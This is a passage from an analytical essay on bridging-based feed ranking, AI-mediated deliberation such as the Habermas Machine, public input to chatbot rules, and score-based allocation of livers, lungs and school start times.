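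Community Notes decides which annotations appear, but the feed still ranks posts by predicted engagement. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 American users to one of five alternative feed rankings or a control group. They used a browser extension to alter what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

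| Ranking | What it did | Separate effect on the polarisation index, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
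| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, about as much as it normally widens in the United States in two and a half years. Some of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers found no effect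 on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but this was one of many secondary outcomes.

Only Diverse Approval selected posts by whether both sides were expected to approve, and it had no significant effect on polarisation by itself. The approach may still work, since the estimate was in the same direction as the others and only 1,433 people received this ranking. Diverse Approval also used a language model to predict what average partisans would approve of, whereas Community Notes uses ratings from people whose disagreements are on record. The experiment is good evidence that changing a feed can slightly reduce hostility, but it provides little evidence about bridging in the strict sense.

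The same is true of an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X used a browser extension for ten days. It left their feeds alone for the first three days. A language model then checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Compared with a control group, people whose feeds moved flagged posts down felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people whose feeds added such posts felt 2.48 degrees colder. Neither change measurably affected likes, reposts or time on the platform.

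Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, so their figure is not directly comparable with the 1.5-degree change in the gap between parties. Their ranking did not take agreement into account. Together with the Challenge, their experiment suggests that an operator can slightly improve relations between opposing groups by demoting hostile posts, whether or not anybody on the other side approves of the remaining posts.

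### Whether bridging finds a collective interest

The best reason to think that it does comes from the jury theorem's requirement that judgments be independent. People with the same politics tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. If people with opposite biases accept the same claim, neither bias is a likely explanation. Ovadya and Thorburn similarly report that approval from unexpected sources is thought to correlate with accuracy and good faith. This reasoning suits Community Notes fairly well, since many notes concern facts, such as whether a photograph shows the event a post claims it shows. It is less convincing for questions about what people should do, where disagreement may come from a real conflict of interests rather than bias.

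The result also depends on which divide the software models. Suppose each resident of the town choosing a bus timetable approves the two options best for them. The group of 60 approves A and C, the group of 30 approves B and C, and the group of 10 approves B and D.

| Divide that the software models | Approval of B in each camp | Approval of C in each camp | Timetable that bridging selects |
|---|---|---|---|
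| The 60 against the other 40 | 0% and 100% | 100% and 75% | C |
| The 10 against the other 90 | 100% and 33% | 0% and 100% | B |

Averaging the camps' approval rates gives the same winners here as multiplying them. If the software treats all three groups as separate, no timetable has supporters in all three, even though the residents' opinions are the same under every grouping. Software that divides residents along the line that explains the most disagreement will tend to find the largest and most persistent divide, which may not be the one that matters for the decision.

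Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence of this problem in Community Notes. When they let the model use two lines instead of one, its errors on unseen ratings fell by 6%, while a third line reduced them by only another 0.3%. They interpret the main line as left against right, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second matters most for notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second line and 11.7% of those most divisive on it.

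Adding a second line would not automatically qualify the unpublished notes for publication. Their intercepts are low in both versions of the model, so the present rule would still reject them, and some may be less helpful. More ratings will not settle whether a note should need agreement across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either, which is more permissive, so the operator would have to decide.

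Bridging helps a minority only if it forms one of the modelled camps. If 90% of the 30 raters and 10% of the 70 approved a note, it would have only 34 approvals but the same intercept as note 1, so the smaller camp would do better than if approvals were simply counted. The note would still rank below note 2, and if it were a complaint about how the larger camp treats the smaller one, the larger camp could keep its score low by withholding approval. A minority scattered across both camps gets no help. If a tenth of each camp lived beside a noisy road and only those residents approved a statement about the noise, its score would be 0.10, however justified the complaint.

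Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge arguments that conflict can drive social change, and that some divides should not be bridged because one side does not respect human rights. They also note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged group, so both sides could approve of hostile content about it. They respond that bridging may need additional constraints. But a constraint against shared prejudice has to come from outside the bridging score, since both sides approve of the content the constraint is meant to exclude. It has to rest on a standard that people accept for other reasons, such as equality before the law.

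Ovadya and Thorburn also reply that critics often mistake the goal of bridging, which they define as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides", not moving everyone to the political centre or ending conflict. People can value how an opponent argues while still disagreeing. Showing them more content from the other side is not enough, because it sometimes makes relations worse. Approval from both sides is only one sign that content serves the goal, and they recommend checking it against others, such as surveys of how people feel about their opponents. Mutual trust is plausibly a good that people can only have together, so this version of bridging has a better claim to serve a collective interest than a rule that only rewards joint approval.

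It is hard to establish that ranking by agreement between opposing groups serves a collective interest. Both groups may like cat videos, and promoting them would raise joint approval without improving political discussion. Measures of hostility can also conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so somebody would have to judge whether relations had improved overall.

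They add that critics should compare the risks of bridging with those of engagement ranking, which platforms adopted with much less scrutiny. This is a strong reply for a social media feed, because some ranking is unavoidable and engagement ranking has no particular tendency to build trust. It is weaker for a public decision, where the residents beside the noisy road might otherwise take their complaint to a council or a court. A court can uphold a complaint that neither camp supports. The residents could also explain the noise to their neighbours, some of whom might change their minds, whereas a bridging score reflects only the opinions people held when they voted.

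## Agreement reached through deliberation and public input

If neighbours change their minds after discussing a noisy road, any rule that combines the town's opinions will start from different opinions. Political theorists call this exchange of reasons deliberation, and many think a decision has a better claim to serve the public if people hear each other's reasons before voting.

Deliberation is hard to arrange for a large population. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin. An election can include everyone and count them equally, but few voters examine the issues together. A citizens' assembly gives a small, randomly selected group the time to do so, but excludes everyone else. Online forums are open to all, but organised interests can dominate them. Researchers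 have tested whether language models could ease these trade-offs.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is a system of language models that looks for common ground among people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants belonged to small groups, usually of five, but never spoke to one another. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

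1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the best candidates.
5. Participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
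6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The software uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements. Participants rank them, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. If one candidate beats every other head-to-head by majority vote, the method picks it. If the majorities form a cycle instead, the method uses their sizes to choose a winner. The researchers chose it because near-copies of a statement do not split the vote, whereas the Borda count is sensitive to them.

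A language model can also propose options that nobody had put forward, which a voting rule cannot do. Suppose that, for the town choosing a bus timetable, the model writes a candidate statement recommending timetable C plus taxis for the ten residents whom C serves badly. Say the taxis raise the benefit to each of the ten from 2 to 6 and lower everyone else's by 0.5. The benefits are then 7.5 for each of the sixty, 6.5 for each of the thirty and 6 for each of the ten. Everyone does better than under the present timetable, and nobody does worse than under B.

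The vote doesn't ensure that this compromise statement wins. If the sixty rank the options purely by their own benefit, timetable A still beats it by 60 to 40. The compromise can win only if some of the sixty care about the ten, or about reaching an agreement, by the time they rank the statements. So the case for this kind of system depends on whether taking part changes what people will endorse.

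### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom the researchers recruited through an online platform. To compare the software with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one person in each the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the software's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals. The software's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, although participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the software's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in whether the two sets of statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

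Participants preferred the statement revised in response to the critiques to the first one in 64 to 68% of cases. In a separate experiment, they ranked revisions based on the critiques above revisions by software that had not received them, so the preference was not just a result of extra effort.

Tessler and colleagues also found that agreement within groups increased. They measured it as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, which grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides typically moves this gap by 40 points, so the increase is equivalent to roughly one change of side in every five discussions. After most rounds, people reported that their view had not changed.

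Exchanging written reasons alone did not produce this effect. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not increase. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. Perhaps people converge because they see a well-made statement meant to represent everyone, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

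The researchers also checked whether the software ignored minorities. They used a language model to place each text on a scale from disagreeing to agreeing with the proposal, and estimated how much each side had contributed to the group's statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Overall, participants still moved towards the majority's position.

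In spring 2023, a sample of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other traits took part in an online assembly. They were split into groups, which all discussed the same nine questions over three one-hour sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
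| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The groups met separately, so a shift in the same direction is some evidence that discussion brought out a shared view. But this analysis was exploratory, and the evidence for the last three shifts was marginal. The groups also used the same software and wording, either of which could have pushed them the same way. The researchers found no link between slanted statements and changes of opinion, and views on Brexit did not change.

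### Objections to the Habermas Machine

Habermas might not have considered using software to maximise agreement a form of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by Volpe (2025), who argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised to reach consensus. On this view, such software may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views together. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that Habermas cared about how people's attitudes change when they have to justify themselves to one another, and that adding statements together is no substitute for this.

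One reply is that common ground need not mean having the same opinion. A statement can record where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. The reply is reasonable, but the software selects statements by predicted approval, which is a proxy for common ground, so it will record a disagreement only if participants are likely to approve of a statement that includes it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that maximising approval in a large group could produce short, bland statements with little content.

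One proposal is to handle large groups in stages. Software could divide 1,000 residents among 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, and then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage, which would be much easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. However, the outcome could depend on the seating. If every stage followed its majority, 216 residents could determine the final statement, provided that six of them sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters.

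Participants in the experiments had no real political stakes, so they had little reason to misrepresent their views. In a town where the statement affected the bus routes, the sixty might call any change to timetable A intolerable, and the software has no way to check whether they mean it. It doesn't check facts either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine as suitable only for people who are already informed, so organisers would have to provide expert evidence separately, as citizens' assemblies usually do.

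Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, the group statement will represent only those who trust the software.

Those who do join still need to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this demand on people's attention as the main limit on such systems and explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save effort, but if residents never heard the arguments their representatives exchanged, those arguments could not change their minds, and the sixty would know no more about the ten's situation than before.

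### A list of statements instead of one

A group can deliberate well and still disagree, and a single statement may then hide what a council most needs to know. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues proposed a short list of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size. For $n$ people and $k$ statements, each statement should represent about $n/k$ people.

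In the procedure Revel and Pénigaud describe, people first write answers to open questions. A language model then drafts a statement meant to get the highest possible rating from the least satisfied of the $n/k$ people who like it most. Another model predicts how everyone would rate the statement. The software counts the $n/k$ people with the highest predicted ratings as represented, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the rest until the list of statements is full.

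Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list meets a version of justified representation. The basic condition requires that whenever at least $n/k$ people all approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something on the list. Their version uses ratings instead of approvals and assigns each person to one statement. In practice, the guarantee depends on how accurately the model predicts people's ratings of each statement.

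Suppose each of the town's 100 residents gives the highest rating to a statement recommending the timetable that is best for them. A list of ten statements has one for every ten residents, so the procedure produces six for the group of sixty, three for the group of thirty and one for the group of ten. A list of four has one for every 25 residents. Two statements might represent fifty of the sixty, and a third might represent 25 of the thirty. The fourth would then have to cover the remaining ten of the sixty, five of the thirty and all of the ten. The group of ten is not entitled to its own statement, because whoever chose a list of four set the minimum group size at 25.

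The method could also help minorities that bridging overlooks. If ten of the town's 100 residents live beside the noisy road, with some in each political camp, a list of ten statements has room for their complaint. The basic condition doesn't guarantee that the complaint will appear, because the condition is met if just one of the ten approves of another statement on the list. Assigning each person to one statement helps if all ten rate the complaint above everything else.

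Participants in the original study rated statements from this procedure about as highly as statements a language model wrote when simply asked for them. The reason to prefer the more complicated method is therefore its guarantee, which protects people whom an ordinary summary might leave out without the other participants noticing.

Representing disagreement and finding consensus are different tasks for a system. A consensus statement should leave out a demand that most of the group rejects, but leaving the same demand out of a list of opinions might misrepresent the population. A list also leaves the decision open. A council that received the ten statements would know what each group wanted and roughly how many people wanted it, but would still have to choose a timetable.

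### Public input to the rules for chatbots

AI companies have used related methods to ask the public how chatbots should behave. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI technique, a model learns to judge its own responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. In Huang, Siddarth and colleagues' *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. Participants used Polis to propose guidelines and vote on each other's. *C3AI* (2025) explains that the researchers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and evaluated a model on the result.

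*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the public's model performed as well as or better than the comparison model. It also sees an advantage in constitutions because outsiders can read and debate them, whereas the values in ordinary training come from many separate choices by paid raters. But it objects that the process amounts to majority rule, because principles supported by most participants govern everyone. The seriousness of this problem depends on how the researchers select the principles, since Polis can also rank statements by agreement across groups. Under either selection rule, the public did not make the final decision, because four of the researchers turned the votes into principles.

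A public constitution can also fail to change the model's behaviour, so participants who win a vote on a principle might see little difference in the chatbot. *C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on one follows any particular principle.

OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec, a document that defines how the company wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, reviewed the behaviour of OpenAI's models without reading the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained each ranking.

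A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and on average participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. If the 80% counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree half the time. The model had also learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it read the rules, so agreement with the model is not quite agreement with the document. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

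OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

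OpenAI kept the decision for itself, and it had a good reason not to adopt participants' rankings automatically. Participants judged one prompt at a time, so they did not consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate opinion on a large scale. But they could have considered such risks if OpenAI had described them and let people discuss them. The survey collected participants' reasons without letting them respond to one another's, and the deliberation took place inside the company.

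OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in "to help keep humanity in control". The survey gave participants some worthwhile influence, but control requires more. Participants depend on a company's goodwill if it can decline any of their proposals without having to justify the decision to them.

### Whether the results should bind anyone

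Revel and Pénigaud argue that tools of this kind can help a population discover what it might want, including agreements that party politics has hidden, but that the results should not bind companies or governments. They compare the results to a compass, which indicates a direction without prescribing a route.

Revel and Pénigaud first argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedures used to represent it. Different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings, as they do in the town. The way people are asked also matters. A secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure, can give a different result from a public one, which makes them answerable for their votes, and neither is obviously the better measure of what people really want. Revel and Pénigaud add that people's preferences depend on the options they think they have, and that there is no consensus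 on what the general will is.

The premise about elicitation is well supported, but some views are much more sensitive to the procedure than others. In the online assembly, opinion on prisons moved by 15 percentage points while opinion on Brexit did not move. This sensitivity does not make all procedures equally good. If a resident supports timetable A until she learns that it leaves ten people without a useful bus, her later opinion is better evidence of what she thinks the town should do. A premise about whether a collective will exists also cannot establish that people have no shared interests. In Braess's example, every driver gains when the connecting road closes, whatever opinions a survey records.

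More seriously, the argument applies equally to elections and other forms of public input. If imperfect methods of eliciting people's views ruled out binding decisions, no public body could make any. Voters choose between a few candidates, each of whom stands for dozens of policies, so a resident who supports a councillor because of her position on schools may appear to endorse her plan for the buses. Elected bodies often know little about the range of opinion on a particular issue, and people with more time and money can have more influence in ordinary consultations. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8 to 13% of the people invited to citizens' assemblies agree to take part, and that organisers usually define the question in advance.

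Revel and Pénigaud anticipate this reply and give other reasons why voting is different. A voter can see that her ballot counts once, like everybody else's, but if a system infers her wishes from a paragraph, she cannot check whether it treated her paragraph as it treated the others. She also has nobody to hold to account. A language model can generate plausible reasons for almost any output and bears no responsibility for them, whereas a councillor who gives dishonest reasons can lose the next election.

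They also worry that people might defer to the software. If people believed it had captured exactly what the public wanted, they might treat opponents as mistaken about their own will, much as Rousseau treats the citizen who votes with the minority. An election is too crude for anyone to claim convincingly that it has captured the public's will exactly, which leaves room for dissent. The danger is real in principle, but the study of people's willingness to take part suggests that many currently distrust AI in this role.

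These arguments are strong against a system that replaces the vote but weaker against one that only drafts proposals. The computer in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955) replaces the vote by interviewing one citizen and then deciding who will govern. With the Habermas Machine, participants choose among the shortlisted statements by ranking them, and its developers say they do not intend it to produce binding policies on its own. A town could use it to draft options for the timetable and then hold an ordinary referendum. Residents could check the count, and the council could be responsible for carrying out the result.

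The software would still influence the decision through the options it offered. The ten could vote for taxis only if taxis were on the ballot, and a reward model that predicted their opinions wrongly might have excluded the idea before anybody saw it. Committees and civil servants have the same power when they draft options for a council. The town could limit this power by publishing the rejected drafts and letting any group of residents add an option if it met a minimum size, set low enough for the ten to qualify.

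## Public services allocated by a score

A transplant service has only hours to find a patient for a donated liver, which is too little time to debate each case, so it has to choose a rule in advance and have software apply it to each donor. Transplant services and school districts don't sell advertising, and they usually state publicly what their formulas are for. If such a formula produces decisions that people reasonably resent, the profit motive is unlikely to be the reason.

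### How the Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients

Until March 2018, the local transplant centre in the UK usually had the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme. When a donor is brain-dead, software now ranks adults on waiting lists across the country. Emergency patients and several smaller groups, including some children, take priority over this ranking. When a donor has died because their heart stopped, centres still choose among their own patients.

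According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group that began in 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined the list. The system could offer each liver to the patient likely to die soonest without it (need), the patient likely to live longest afterwards (utility), or the patient whose expected survival would increase most (benefit). The British Liver Trust, a charity, points out that a different patient would get the liver under each goal. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* reports a simulation of the three rules, based on 1,287 registrations and 629 donors in 2013.

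| Rule | Died waiting or became too ill for a transplant | Expected years of life, waiting and after transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The utility rule produces fewer years of life than the need rule, presumably because it is based only on survival after a transplant and so passes over people who then die waiting. The benefit rule produces the most, but only 75 years of life (1.4%) more than the need rule, and the number of deaths is the same under both.

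The service chose benefit. Its Transplant Benefit Score relies on two statistical models. One uses records of people on the waiting list to predict how long a patient would survive without a transplant. The other uses records of past transplants to predict how long the same patient would survive with the particular liver on offer. The score is the area between the two survival curves over five years:

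$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{5\ \text{years}} \big(S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $S(t)$ is the predicted probability that the patient will still be alive at time $t$. The area under each curve is the number of days the patient can expect to live during those five years, out of a possible 1,826. A patient who can expect 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300. The models use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood-test results and type of disease, and six about the donor. The highest scorer gets the first offer, subject to rules on blood group and body weight.

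The scheme also provides for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions such as severe, untreatable itching that can make life miserable without posing an immediate risk of death. These patients would seldom rank first on expected survival. For each donor, the software therefore makes a random draw that gives a separate list of them, ranked by waiting time, a 10% chance of the offer. The draw acts as a constraint that keeps the group from being outscored every time. NHS Blood and Transplant based the percentage on the group's share of registrations and has raised it from 3% at the launch.

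### Why the five-year limit matters

Suppose a liver suits two patients. A transplant would extend the older patient's remaining life from one year to ten, and the younger patient's from three years to thirty.

| Years that the score counts | Benefit to the older patient | Benefit to the younger patient | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | Older |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | Older |
| 15 | 9 | 12 | Younger |
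| No limit | 9 | 27 | Younger |

With a five-year limit, the younger patient gets no credit for 25 of the 30 years the transplant would provide. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change the order, which changes only when the limit passes twelve. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations attribute the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and say it underestimates the benefit to younger people.

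Researchers modelled how age affects the allocation score, using data on 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over were no sicker on average than those aged 25 to 49, according to UKELD, a standard measure of liver disease severity. Yet their median allocation score was 1,317, compared with 706 for the younger group. Almost all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. Predicted survival with a transplant was nearly the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days.

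Both groups could expect to live for most of the five years after a transplant, so the post-transplant half of the calculation hardly distinguishes them. A score meant to measure benefit therefore ends up close to a ranking by risk of death, which may be why the need and benefit rules performed so similarly in the simulation. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the waiting list's usual minimum, but many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

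The score may still be right about who is in danger. Older people may well die sooner from equally severe disease, and after the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. However, the researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate.

There is also a reason to favour the older patient in the example. If another suitable liver arrives after eighteen months, giving him the first one saves both patients, but if the younger patient gets it, the older patient dies. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, but for many patients the alternative is a later transplant. A short limit happens to favour people who cannot wait. It works against the younger patient only if someone older and sicker is on the list each time a liver arrives, which is what patient groups fear.

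Waiting also causes harm that the score does not measure. One person who had a transplant at 39 told the charities about spending more than three years on the list, becoming too ill to work and doing little but sleep on the sofa. The survival calculation gives a day like that the same weight as a day in good health.

### How the scheme performed and changed

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after transplant did not worsen. Some contributors belong to the groups that developed the scheme, but they used national registry data, and the results match the simulation's predictions.

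Later figures are less encouraging. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that 10 to 11% of patients used to die or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since 2018 the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted transplants during part of this period, so neither the early improvement nor the later figures can be attributed to the score alone.

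Younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to agediscrimination.info. NHS Blood and Transplant replied publicly that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. That defends the scheme's aim, but the charities were also asking whether five years of predicted survival was a good measure of that aim.

The service updated the estimates in the score's models in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the statistical analysis had found that effect significant. It also made an adjustment after the algorithm produced an unintended result for liver cancer patients. So the service was willing to overrule the fitted model when it distrusted the model's output.

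In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme and consulted patients. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults, describes the draft recommendations in its reply, *NLOS*. The committee proposed a score based on need that would include measures of quality of life and more clinical information. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal, and a public tool would calculate their scores. PSC Support also complained that the service had not carried out some changes agreed more than five years earlier.

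The simulation suggests that switching from benefit to need would reduce expected years of life only slightly. Manas (2025) announced in the December issue of *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the researchers who had criticised the score's treatment of age. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

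A patient who misses out on a liver because it goes to someone sicker can reasonably see this as bad luck, as Pettit's tough-luck test requires, because the service announced its rule in advance and the software applies the same formula to every patient on the main list. A young patient who keeps missing out because the calculation stops at five years has a stronger complaint, particularly if officials know about the problem, leave agreed changes undone and offer no way to appeal, since the wait is then partly a result of the institution's choices.

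The younger patients' complaint is mostly about the measure, which leaves out later years and the quality of life on the waiting list. They have less reason to object to adding up benefits, since an accurate sum of all the extra years would often favour them. The older patient could object to that sum by saying, as Rawls might, that another person's extra decades do not compensate him for dying within a year. Changing the measure would still require deciding how much weight to give later years against an immediate risk of death.

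### Boston's school timetable

A school bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times. Suppose a high school starts at 7:30 and two elementary schools start at 8:30 and 9:30. If each school needs ten buses, the same ten can serve all three. If the district moves the high school to 8:30 so that teenagers can sleep longer, two schools will need buses at the same time. Either taxpayers pay for ten more buses, or the elementary school that starts at 8:30 moves to 7:30 and its younger children start an hour earlier.

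Boston's public schools faced a much larger version of this problem. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the district's competition for better bus routes. The team's algorithm assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, it reduced the fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, saving an estimated $5 million a year.

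Start times are harder to optimise because the cost of each school's start time depends on those of the other schools. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, note that staggered starts reduce transport costs, but that a timetable can also be inequitable or harm students' health. They cite medical evidence against early starts for high schools. Their software could search for a good timetable once the district had decided how much weight to give cost, equity and health.

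The plan the district published in December 2017 would have increased the share of high school students starting after 8:00 from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. It was also meant to spread the most convenient times more evenly between racial groups, since white students had been more likely to have them. But it would have changed the hours at most schools and started some elementary schools at 7:15. Parents protested, and the superintendent withdrew the plan within weeks. The district kept the bus routes and, as K-12 Dive reports, continued to work with the researchers on transport.

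On one reading, organised families blocked a new timetable that served a shared interest of the city's children. The old timetable also disadvantaged some people, including teenagers who had to get up too early, but they were used to it and had no new announcement to protest. Families who would have gained from the plan had less reason to attend a public meeting than those who would have lost. Bertsimas told an interviewer that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture".

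The other reading is that the software found the best timetable by a standard that families had never accepted. A parent can agree that teenagers need more sleep without agreeing that her six-year-old should start at 7:15 to make a later start for teenagers affordable. If the school day ends in the early afternoon, a parent who cannot leave work has to pay for childcare. This is hardest on people with low pay and fixed shifts, so a plan that distributes start times equally between groups can still burden some groups more than others.

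The protests alone do not settle which reading is right, because they do not measure how many families would have preferred the new timetable. A survey beforehand could have helped if it had explained the trade-off, rather than only asking which start time people liked, and had compared the answers of richer and poorer families. Both readings could also be true, since some parents may have been defending an advantage while others faced a serious new burden.

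The second reading describes the more basic failure. Officials had to decide, at least implicitly, how many early starts for young children to accept in exchange for later starts for teenagers. Many families seem to have learned of this tradeoff only when they saw their own school's new hours. Better routing could not have fixed this, although the district could have used some of its savings to keep more buses and avoid the earliest starts.

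A family given a 7:15 start could have seen it as bad luck if it had accepted the district's priorities and could check that they applied equally to every school. There were so many possible timetables that the software could probably have found another that scored almost as well and gave the early start to a different school. If so, families would have had a good case for assigning early starts by lottery or rota. The same test applies to the early starts teenagers had under the old timetable. Those also resulted from past decisions, and withdrawing the plan spared officials from having to justify them.

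### The composite score for lungs in the United States

One way to avoid Boston's problem is to ask people about the trade-offs before setting the weights. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for sharing organs in the United States, did this before it introduced a 100-point composite score for allocating lungs in March 2023.

| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
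| Risk of death without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Access for children (20) and for people who once donated an organ themselves (5) | 25 |
| Difficulty of finding a match because of blood type, height or immune sensitivity | 15 |
| Ease of transporting the lungs | 10 |

Under the old rules, candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital generally came first, so a very ill patient just outside the circle could rank behind a healthier one inside it. The older score also gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the transplant, and counted only the first year of survival. The composite score replaced the circle with points that decrease gradually with distance, and counts survival over five years.

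To help set the weights, the network invited patients, clinicians and other members of the public to compare the considerations two at a time and say how much more important one was than the other. Someone who thought urgency was three times as important as transport, for example, would split 100 points between them, giving 75 to urgency and 25 to transport. The organisers combined the answers into average weights. A committee made the final choice after considering these averages and simulations of what different weights would do.

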